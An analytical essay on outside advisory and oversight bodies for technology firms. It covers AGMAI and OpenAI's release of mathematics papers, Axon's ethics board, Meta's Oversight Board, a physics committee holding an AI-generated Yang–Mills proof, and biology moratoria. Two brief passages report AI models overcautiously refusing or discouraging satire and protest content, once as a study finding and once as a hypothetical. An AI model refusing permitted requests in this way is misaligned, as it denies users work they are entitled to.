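AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. The rest of the document explains how laboratories should publish results if they continue. The group surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies in about a week. It says its recommendations have the support of "a clear plurality", which means more support than any alternative but perhaps less than half. The survey asked about results that OpenAI had announced without details, so it is better evidence for the advice on publishing than for the request to stop.

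The group objects to private testing partly on grounds of fairness. According to The Indian Express, the group warned that such testing could create a two-tier system, in which AI laboratories get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become strangers in their own field. Capucci (2026) welcomed the advice in a post and summarised another part of it as a claim that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models.

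The group's advice on publication depends on whether anyone understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual customs of posting the paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. Most of the advice concerns papers that nobody yet understands well enough to treat this way.

A laboratory that releases such a paper should first use its models to search the literature, and should credit whoever first had an idea even if the model found it independently. It should also write a version that mathematicians can read, with a proper introduction and precise statements. Wood had told The Harvard Crimson that AI output often contains plagiarism and fails to present ideas clearly. The group accepts that current models may not meet mathematicians' standards of attribution or writing, but expects laboratories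 to do their best before leaving the rest to others.

The laboratory should then put the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, where each version has a permanent identifier. It should also publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Where possible, it should formalise the proof by translating it into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check each step. The group also suggests providing data that match each part of the readable proof to the corresponding code.

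A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its model failed to solve. Readers need that number to interpret the successes, because a hundred solutions from 150 attempts would suggest a very capable system, whereas a hundred from 10,000 might mean that the company had found the few problems that suited its model.

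AGMAI also wants laboratories to help pay for people to understand what the models have produced. Existing nonprofit institutions with established procedures for awarding grants would decide who gets the money, not the laboratories or the group. This protects the group from a conflict of interest, since its members know many of the people who would apply.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, a week after the group published its advice. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, and OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said publicly that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also said it would continue to test its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences.

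The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI did. It draws on these two reports and on IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
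|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused, and plans to continue |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, with procedures for revisions and citations; said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries for selected problems |
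| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Published estimates of the computing used; the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised about 42 percent of the main results and promised more |
| Count failed attempts and explain the choice of problems | Published statistics on the problems it tried |
| Cite earlier work and write clearly | Promised better citations and writing in future releases |
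| Fund human understanding of the results | Later offered to fund a conference and pledged $5 million towards access to models |

OpenAI rejected the request to stop but followed some of the advice on publication. Some of its actions are weak evidence of the group's influence, because it had formalised its August results in Lean before the group existed and had presumably meant to publish the new ones at some point. The count of attempts and the procedures for revisions are better evidence, because Hairer had complained that earlier releases appeared on company websites with very poor scholarship. Determining how much was due to the group would require seeing OpenAI's release plan as of mid-September.

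OpenAI's refusal to publish its prompts is the hardest to explain. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that a single AI agent produced nearly all of the results from a single prompt. Publishing the prompts would therefore have taken little work. Outsiders can't repeat or fairly assess the experiment without them, though OpenAI may regard them as a trade secret.

The number of attempts is useful but easy to misread. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9 percent, but this is not the model's success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. The group had asked specifically about failures on problems of comparable difficulty, because a failure on a famous conjecture is much less informative than one on a routine exercise.

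GitHub also only partly meets the recommendation on repositories, because it belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI runs the collection itself. But GitHub keeps a public history, which soon let readers see what OpenAI had changed. Techno-Science reports that on 7 October OpenAI removed three manuscripts, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

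A study published on the day of the release shows why the group wanted data connecting each proof to its code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code and found that they did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, which would mean that a computer had checked a different argument from the one mathematicians were trying to understand. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

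OpenAI defends its continued testing by saying that AI could eventually give researchers new tools for making discoveries. That may well be true, but it does not answer the group's objection that only the company can use these tools now. OpenAI would have given a stronger reply by setting a date for giving outsiders access to the model. The later fund for access partly addresses the objection, but not every mathematician can apply. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told The Observer that no institution in Romania, her native country, is eligible, and that most countries are in the same position.

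### The Association for Human Mathematics

The harshest criticism came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional organisation that opposes any work with AI companies. Its statement (AHM, 2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advisory group's advice while claiming legitimacy from having consulted the group. It calls the release of more than 700 files a show of power rather than scholarship, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

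The Association's reading of the recommendations is largely right, although it would probably have objected to any large release. Its 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, according to The Indian Express. The recommendations begin with the request to stop, but a newspaper reader who learned only that OpenAI had drawn on the group's advice would not have known about that request. IBTimes Australia adds that the group has not endorsed OpenAI's findings.

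AGMAI expected companies to refuse its first request, so it wrote most of its document for those that would. It decided that better citations and a count of failures were still worth asking for. People who think the research itself is harmful will see this as helping OpenAI look respectable. Those who expect the research to happen anyway will see the 4,000 attempts as information that the public might never have received. The two sides disagree mainly about whether mathematicians could slow OpenAI down by refusing to help. If mathematicians had refused to advise the company in September, it would probably have made little difference, because OpenAI had already solved the problems without them.

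OpenAI followed less of the advice in its next announcement. On 26 October it reported three more results, including a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. AGMAI had asked laboratories to make papers readable before handing them to others, but Infobae reports that OpenAI presented the results as "raw research data" and asked outside specialists to form groups to check them. OpenAI published the model's output for two of the results. According to Hindustan Times, it withheld the third, a proof about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

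At a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many complained that AI laboratories were not keeping their promises to be more transparent, Hindustan Times reports. Several mathematicians, including Hairer, voiced concern about access. He told The Observer that leaving a main research tool in the hands of two American companies was an enormous problem for the field. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for new talks with the companies, according to Infobae.

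### Axon and face recognition

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and most of the body cameras worn by US police, set up a more formal panel in 2018. Its AI Ethics Board included outside experts in computing, law, policing and civil liberties. The board could only make recommendations, but Axon sometimes consulted it about products before developing them, which was an unusual advantage.

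In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and pointed to evidence that it worked less well for women and people of colour. Axon accepted the conclusion the same day and said it would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being, but it continued to research the technology.

Axon did follow published advice, but it gave up less than it may seem because the advice also served its commercial interest. A month earlier, San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition, and California soon barred the technology from police body cameras for three years. A product that misidentified people would also have brought lawsuits against Axon's customers.

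The commitment had no end date, but it gave nobody the right to enforce it. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon called the trial early field research. By then face recognition had improved considerably, and the ethics board that gave the original advice no longer existed in its old form. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside review.

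### The vote on armed drones

That board broke up over Axon's drone project. In 2022 the company asked it about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May the board voted eight to four against the trial. The four dissenting votes suggest that members found the question hard, since stunning someone with a drone could prevent a fatal shooting.

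On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Drones would be kept inside schools and other public places, and people would use security cameras there to help direct them.

The same day, the board publicly disclosed its vote, said it had pleaded with Axon to hold back, and objected to the surveillance the new plan would involve. Three days later, on 5 June, Smith said the company was pausing the project. Nine board members published their resignation statement on 6 June, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

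The resignations could have influenced the pause, even though the dates might suggest they came too late. Smith's statement announcing the pause expressed regret that some members had chosen to leave, so he already knew about them. It's harder to separate their effect from that of the other events of that weekend. Civil liberties groups and technology researchers had attacked the plan, and the idea of armed drones in schools was easy to criticise in a headline. Axon also had no finished product, so it could stop work without refunding customers or recalling devices.

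The episode does show that private advice was not enough to stop Axon. The board voted against a much smaller version of the plan and then asked the company not to make the announcement, but Axon made it anyway. The company backed down within four days of the members' public objection. It later created a new advisory council, so it still had outside advisers, while the nine had given up their access to its plans.

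### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight members included psychologists and researchers who study how technology affects children and mental health. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its decisions. On the same day, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting in December. The company therefore announced this policy before the council could have given considered advice on it.

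The launch slipped to the first months of 2026. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that the council had met OpenAI in January and unanimously opposed the plan. Members worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access to it. A feature for adults would depend on OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages, which the newspaper reported had at one stage mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults.

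OpenAI had already postponed the feature again in early March, before the council's opposition became public, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time, and the report also mentioned concerns among its staff and investors. The council got the outcome it wanted about two months after it objected, but there were at least three other explanations. OpenAI did not publicly attribute the decision to the council's advice, and the council had published no advice.

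That silence makes the case less informative than the other two. Outsiders know the council's position only from press reports and cannot tell whether members opposed all erotic content or only launching it before the age checks worked. If OpenAI revives the feature with better age checks, it could say it has addressed the council's concerns, and outsiders could not check that claim against the original advice.

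### When advice changes a decision

A rough way to compare these decisions is to ask what each one cost. Suppose that following the advice costs a developer $c$, and that the developer itself sees a benefit $b$ in following it. If it refuses, there is a probability $p$ that the refusal becomes a public dispute, which would do damage $d$. A developer that thinks only of its own interest follows the advice when

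$$c < b + p\,d.$$

Nobody has measured these quantities for an advisory body, but the inequality helps to explain why the same kind of advice succeeded in one place and failed in another. With face recognition, $c$ was low because the product was unreliable and faced legal bans. With the drones, $c$ was low because there was nothing to sell yet, and the board's statement raised $p$ to 1. OpenAI's refusal to stop testing was public from the start, so $p$ was already 1. The company evidently preferred the criticism to giving up research that its competitors were also doing. Publicity can therefore give a company more reason to follow advice, but that may not be enough to change its decision.

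The evidence is mixed on whether advisers have most influence before a company commits itself in public. Axon and OpenAI both dropped plans that their chief executives had already announced. Neither plan had reached customers, which may matter more than the announcement. AGMAI gave its advice after the model had solved more than 100 problems, which no recommendation could undo, but it could still influence how OpenAI published the results.

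Specific advice helps outsiders as much as it helps the company, because they can check whether the company followed it. Anyone can check whether Axon sells a camera with face matching or whether OpenAI has published its prompts. The advice against using mathematical results as marketing is much harder to check, because every public announcement a company makes is partly marketing. Even the request to stop testing was open to argument, because it did not define "advanced problem". The group could instead ask a company not to start on a named list of open problems until outside mathematicians have had access to the same model for six months. The company might still refuse, but it would be clear what it had refused to do.

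Resignation is a stronger form of publicity because the members give something up, which makes their complaint more credible. At Axon, it worked best as a collective act. A company can replace one member out of twelve, but if nine leave, it no longer has a functioning board. Members can resign only once, however, and afterwards they no longer see the company's plans, so they cannot object to the next one before it becomes public. The threat of resignation is therefore often more useful than resigning, provided that the company believes it. Members with a fee or early access to lose may find it harder to make that threat believable.

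The nine mathematicians hold no post at OpenAI from which they could resign. They could dissolve their group or just stop advising OpenAI, and OpenAI could then no longer cite a current consultation with them in its next release. That would be a smaller loss than a board's collapse, but it would embarrass the company because it sought advisers after a public dispute. They could also take a milder step than the complete withdrawal that the Association for Human Mathematics wants, and tell OpenAI that they will not comment on another batch of results until it publishes the prompts for the last one.

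## Bodies that decide one kind of question

The nine mathematicians can refuse to comment on OpenAI's next batch of results, but they cannot decide whether the company publishes it. Some developers do agree to be bound by outsiders' decisions on one question of that sort, but they decide all the others themselves.

A developer can obey every ruling of a panel that decides one kind of question and still give up very little control. Suppose an AI company lets a panel hear appeals from users whose accounts the company has closed. The panel reinstates a biologist, and the company complies. A week later, the company bans all questions about viruses. The panel can't object because it decides only account appeals and has no say over the company's policies. If the charter also excludes "security cases" and the company decides which cases those are, the company can remove any awkward appeal before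 the panel hears it.

The biologist's position is also weak if the company ignores the panel. She might be able to sue if her contract with the company mentioned the panel's rulings. If the company made its promise only in its own charter, she probably couldn't sue and would have to rely on the company's fear of bad publicity.

### One case at Meta's Oversight Board

Since January 2021, Meta's Oversight Board has made decisions that the company delegates to it. The Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Its charter and bylaws divide questions between the Board and the company roughly as follows.

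| Question | Who can raise it | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Should one post stay up or come down? | A user who has used up Meta's own appeals, or Meta | Carry out the ruling within seven days, unless that would break the law |
| Should identical posts get the same treatment? | Meta, after a ruling | Act if it finds this technically and operationally feasible |
| Should Meta change the rule behind the ruling? | The Board, as a recommendation | Answer in public within 60 days; it may refuse |
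| What should Meta's policy be on a broader issue? | Meta, by requesting an advisory opinion | Answer in public; it may refuse |
| Should Meta rewrite its rules on its own initiative? | Meta | Nothing; it need not consult the Board |

One case from September 2026 began with a television interview in which a volunteer promoted menstrual health education. People ridiculed her with AI-altered versions of the footage, which went viral. Someone reported one of these posts to Meta, which automatically closed both the report and a subsequent appeal, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

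A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Board, which chooses a few cases to hear. A panel of members studies the post, Meta explains its decision and answers questions, and the public can comment. The panel then drafts a ruling, which a majority of the whole Board must approve.

Meta removed the video of the volunteer as bullying once the Board took the case, so the Board helped her before its formal power over the post applied. Its published decision also explained what had gone wrong. A second decision, published at the same time, concerned an AI video that made a Scottish politician appear to say offensive things about refugees. Meta had left it up, partly because none of the organisations it calls trusted partners had flagged it. The Board ruled that Meta should have removed the video under its hateful conduct rules.

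*Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the Oversight Board's decisions as a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, and notes that they can take months. Yoshino and Lemos put the total number of decisions at more than 200 by July 2026, somewhat under 40 a year. At the Board's old average budget of about $38 million a year, each decision cost roughly $1 million, although that budget also paid for recommendations and research.

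The Oversight Board's rulings may have no legal force. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, argues that they "technically bind no one" and that the Board exists at the whim of its creator. Meta, however, tells the public in *Oversight Board Facts* that the Board makes its own decisions even if Meta disagrees. Even without any threat from a court, Meta has good reason to obey, because open defiance over a single post would discredit a body on which it has spent more than $300 million, while removing or restoring the post costs it almost nothing.

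The Oversight Board can also return a decision to the company. In January 2021 Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol, then asked the Board to review the suspension. On 5 May the Board agreed that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters, but found that the rules did not allow an indefinite penalty. It gave Facebook six months to choose another. Facebook complied within a month by announcing a two-year suspension, a length it set itself. People who knew Mark Zuckerberg had predicted that he would wait until the deadline, CJR reported.

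### Recommendations, and who counts them

The Board's recommendations can change how Meta treats millions of posts, while a ruling settles what happens to only one. But Meta may refuse any recommendation, as it did in a 2023 case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. He had threatened political opponents with violence in a video. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him.

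Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board had made more than 300 recommendations by July 2026 and that Meta had adopted about 75 percent of them "either whole or in part". The Board produced this count itself and has an interest in showing that its work has results. Others have repeated the figure as the share that Meta has "implemented", although it includes recommendations adopted only in part. If the Board asked for five changes to a rule and Meta made one, the recommendation could count towards the 75 percent.

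The figure also counts a clearer notice to users the same as a new policy on deepfakes. Meta's record on AI labels is worse than the average suggests. Engadget reports that the company has made few changes and has not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on the subject. One of them followed a fake video of damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, which Meta had not reviewed even though several users had reported it. According to Thubron's *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes*, the Board asked for separate rules on AI-generated content and better automatic detection.

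Recommendations have still led to some changes that a ruling on a post could not have. Under earlier pressure from the Board, Meta overhauled its labelling system and replaced the tag "Made with AI" with the broader "AI info". Thubron adds that people then complained that the new labels were vague and easy to miss. Meta could truthfully report that it had acted on the advice, even though the Board still had reason to think the problem was unsolved.

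A more informative count would record, for each recommendation, what Meta promised, what it did and what changed for users. Someone other than Meta or the Board would have to check the last two, and would need data from Meta to do it.

### The cross-check dispute

The Board has also ruled on cases without knowing important facts about how Meta treated the user. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before the company removed them. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and shielded some of them from the normal rules.

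When Facebook referred Trump's suspension to the Board, it asked for advice on how to treat political leaders but did not mention cross-check until the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. It later told the Board that cross-check affected a "small number of decisions". In October 2021 the Board said publicly that the company had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook conceded that it should not have said "small number", and explained that the number had looked small to staff who handled millions of decisions a day.

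That explanation may be honest, but the Board had needed to know which users the programme covered, and the company's sense of scale did not help with that. Facebook then asked the Board for an advisory opinion on cross-check. The opinion, published in December 2022, concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. It made 32 recommendations, most of which Meta agreed to adopt at least in part.

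The Board asked about Trump's account but did not know enough to recognise that the answer was incomplete, and it obtained a fuller explanation only after a leak. Any body that relies on the developer to answer its questions faces the same risk. A charter can require the developer to disclose any special treatment of the user or product in a case, whether or not the body asks.

### Meta's policy changes of January 2025

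On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The company also loosened its rules on hate speech about immigrants and LGBTQ people, and began relying on user reports to find many kinds of rule-breaking posts, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. These decisions affected far more speech than the Board's rulings had.

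Meta did not consult the Board about the changes, and the Board's charter did not require it to. One of the Board's co-chairs later called the changes a surprise. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that in February a coalition of more than 250 groups urged all the members to resign, arguing that the Board had "no real power". The co-chairs replied that they would examine the new policies through their cases and make recommendations that Meta would have to answer.

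The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the Board's complaint in April that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Board upheld some of Meta's decisions to leave up controversial posts about transgender people, ordered the removal of other posts that contained racist slurs, and made 17 recommendations. According to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes as Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up and did not address the ones that called for removal.

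By staying, the members could criticise the policy with evidence from real posts, and Meta had to answer them publicly, but they could not restore the old rules or the fact-checkers. The coalition was right about the limit of the Board's authority, but that limit had existed since 2019. In 2026 Meta renewed its promise to consult the Board on broad issues through advisory opinions, according to Carozza. Meta still chooses which issues to send to the Board.

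### The proposal to copy the Board at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body would need standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board, of which both are members, uses international human rights law. They suggest that a body could also hold a company to commitments it has already made, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which they note has no enforcement mechanism. Published rulings would also set precedents that outsiders could use and criticise.

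A user might complain that Claude had refused to help her write satire about a head of state. The body would compare the refusal with the constitution and rule that Claude should have helped, and Anthropic would have to comply. Complying would be harder for Anthropic than for Meta, which can restore a post in seconds. A model's answer depends on its training and on the exact wording of the request, so Anthropic might fix this refusal and Claude might still refuse when the next user words the request differently. To give the user a lasting remedy, the body would have to rule on the model's instructions or training, which are closer to the policies that Meta keeps under its own control.

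Some faults also appear only when someone compares many answers. In July 2026 the Board published its own study of ten AI models, including one of Meta's. The researchers asked the models for content such as protest materials and satire about particular governments. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. The models often cited those countries' laws, even though the researchers made the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. The Board needed no authority over the companies to do this research.

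The two members want oversight before a catastrophe, which may be the hardest part of their proposal to reconcile with the Oversight Board's design. An appeals body starts work after someone has seen a harmful post or received a bad answer, but a dangerous training run produces no appeal because no user has used the model yet. The company also holds nearly all the evidence about the run, whereas anyone can read a disputed post. Speed is also a problem, since a Board case can take longer than OpenAI's mathematics model needed to solve its first 100 open problems.

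Yoshino and Lemos accept that AI raises different technical questions and call the Board a work in progress, but they argue that the governance problem is the same because in both cases a private company exercises great power over the public. That is a good argument for outside oversight in general, but it does not establish that the overseer should rule on individual cases. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* likewise calls for an independent layer between corporate self-regulation and the state, which a body with quite different powers could provide.

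A body like the Board would suit decisions that are frequent, narrow and easy to reverse. It could hear appeals from people whose accounts an AI company has closed, or from researchers who were refused access to the company's models. These decisions matter to the people affected, and outsiders can judge them from a small case file.

The Board has its own interest in the proposal, because work for other companies would bring it new money and more credibility while Meta is spending less on it. *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), the Oversight Board's open letter of 1 October, addressed AI developers directly. No other company had publicly shown interest by July. In April, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed a report that Meta had so far declined to let the Board formalise such work, so the Board needs Meta's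 agreement to reduce its dependence on the company.

### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, and left five physicists to decide when to publish the proof.

Physicists use the Yang–Mills equations to describe three of the four known forces, and the predictions match experiments extremely well. The first half of a million-dollar prize problem is to prove that the equations define a consistent theory without any approximations. The second half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have constructed the theory of the strong nuclear force and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles, but it did not claim to have solved the mass gap.

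According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the physics results were the only ones announced that day that OpenAI left to outsiders to release. The company said it would not seek academic credit for its models. The experts it had asked to explain the physics and computer science results would get credit for what they wrote, and would make sure the results credited earlier researchers.

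The physicists called themselves the Shepherding Committee. Its chair, David Gross, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics and works at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara. The other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten, a member of AGMAI. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the project as a "scientific collaboration to interpret an AI result". The members were therefore to explain the proof, judge it and control access to it.

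The committee had no say over the announcement, which OpenAI had already made. It could only decide when outsiders would see the evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the results | The announcement |
| 3 November | The committee reports progress and attaches its rules | No part of the proof |
| 10 November | The committee completes its check of the pure Yang–Mills result | About a million lines of computer code |
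| 25 November | The committee releases everything it holds | The 1,147-page written proof and the other material |

The Hindustan Times reported that the committee at first said it wanted "to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. In their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the definitions and the theorem in OpenAI's Lean version of the proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with the written argument. They promised a full day's notice of any release.

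The statement of 3 November came with a separate list of the committee's rules and procedures. The committee did not explain in that statement, or in its statement of 25 November, who pays its costs or how it handles conflicts of interest. The main conflict may have been over credit rather than money. Members would get credit for explaining a proof that, for a month, nobody outside the project could read, so the arrangement rewarded them for delay even if they never considered this advantage.

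The committee also offered to review other people's work on Yang–Mills theory and received several submissions. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, was already working publicly on the same problem with Ethan Sussman. Anyone who submitted a competing proof would have been asking people with private access to OpenAI's proof to judge it. A published rule on how members could use that access would have helped both sides.

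Preferred access to a company's models may be a further conflict of interest. In *Getting Access* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, writes that he had heard that an invitation-only workshop at KITP led some American theorists to seek such access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is hearsay, and he does not say that any committee member was among these theorists. If any were, a rule limited to fees and shares would not cover that access.

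### The dispute over secrecy

AGMAI called for immediate release soon after the announcement. The committee was doing the opposite of what the group had recommended in September.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, but withheld the written proof, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand". Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* noted that the committee had given no reason for continuing to withhold it. By then the secrecy was protecting little, because within hours other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable explanations and publishing them.

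Woit thought the committee should release everything and disband. He argued that OpenAI had already spread its claims through the press, so withholding the proof only stopped knowledgeable people from challenging them. He also thought the pure Yang–Mills claim was overstated because the proof did not meet a condition in the official description of the prize problem. Under that condition, a proof that a series of approximations must have some limit must also establish important properties of that limit. OpenAI's proof passed the tests the committee had devised to establish that the limit was Yang–Mills theory, but this may not be enough to satisfy the prize rules.

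The claim about the Standard Model is better evidence that secrecy can shield a developer. It was public for 30 days before anyone outside the project could read the argument for it. During that time, readers saw OpenAI's description alongside the names of five eminent physicists, who had not yet assessed that part of the work. When the committee released the material, Woit objected that the theory had no Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass in the Standard Model. He could have been wrong, but other physicists could now check his objection against the material.

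In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues defended checking before release. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Such a fault is serious because a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. For example, a construction might meet the general conditions for a quantum field theory but describe particles that never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work.

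These faults were real, and it took experts to find them. But the Cambridge team found the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code after both were public. Outsiders can do this kind of checking too, and the committee could have checked a public proof just as carefully. The committee's best reason for a delay is that readers tend to remember the first version, including its false credits and exaggerations, and may never see the correction. That reason is weaker here because OpenAI had already announced the result.

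The committee compared its delay to the few days that moderators hold papers on the preprint server physicists use. But the server does not advertise a paper's conclusions during the hold. A developer that wants a check before publication could submit the material privately and announce the result on the day the committee releases the proof.

### Who should set the delay

On 25 November the committee still believed that a short, fixed delay was useful, but concluded that the group applying the delay should not set the policy. It wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably run by a professional society. Until they did, it would not delay release. It published all the remaining material, labelled each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about.

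The reasoning is sound, and it was an unusual concession from people who had just been using that power. A group that sets its own delay can extend it whenever the work proves difficult, and it also judges whether the extra time was worthwhile. This committee's members also stood to gain exclusive access and academic credit. Meta's control over which questions reach the Oversight Board creates a similar problem, although in that case the developer sets the limits.

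A professional society would also have interests at stake, since many of its members may want access to the same models. It also could not bind OpenAI, which could publish a proof itself or choose a more compliant group for the next one. The committee wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, but the other authors who sent it their work could still publish at any time. The delay applied to OpenAI's material only because OpenAI had agreed to it.

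A charter could set the length of the delay before the developer hands over any material. The committee completed its first check 15 days after the announcement, so a three-week limit would have left it time to spare. After three weeks, the host would automatically publish the material with whatever warnings the members had written by then. Neither the members nor the developer could extend the period, and the developer could not announce the result before the period ended.

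## Outside panels that could stop research in biology and medicine

The physicists who held OpenAI's proof could delay its publication, but the research was already finished. Since the 1970s, biology and medicine have had outside panels that could stop research before it began or while it was under way. Few had a formal veto, and most advised a body with power over the researchers, such as a funder, a city council or a drug regulator.

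| Panel | What it could stop | What backed it up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists who signed a public letter, 1974 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Their colleagues' opinion | Scientists waited about seven months |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, from 1974 | Risky gene splicing, by advising on federal guidelines | Loss of federal grants | At least one researcher lost his funding |
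| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, 1976–77 | Gene splicing in one city, by advising its council | City law | Riskier work waited about seven months, then went ahead under extra rules |
| Monitoring board of a clinical trial | That trial, by advising the company | The drug regulator and a stopping rule agreed in advance | Pfizer ended a 15,000-patient trial within about a day |
| Institutional review board | Any study of people that it reviews | Federal regulations | A real veto, but some researchers can choose their board |
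| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, 2011–12 | Full publication of two bird flu papers, by advising the government | The goodwill of the journals and the funder | The journals waited for months, then published |

### The gene-splicing moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, which became known as gene splicing or recombinant DNA. Some worried about what might happen if a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus escaped from a laboratory. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided to ask scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July.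 The request was fairly narrow. Time's *Doomsday* describes it as covering experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The signatories could not enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first in the history of science and says that scientists observed it universally. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach might have escaped notice. But a biologist who broke the moratorium would probably have had trouble publishing the result, which removed most of the reason for breaking it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and scientists could expect the moratorium to be temporary.

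The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they thought a few experiments should not go ahead for the time being.

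Berg and several of the other signatories did gene-splicing research themselves. This made their warning more credible, because they were giving something up, but it also meant that people with a stake in the research decided when it was safe to start again.

### The committee at the National Institutes of Health

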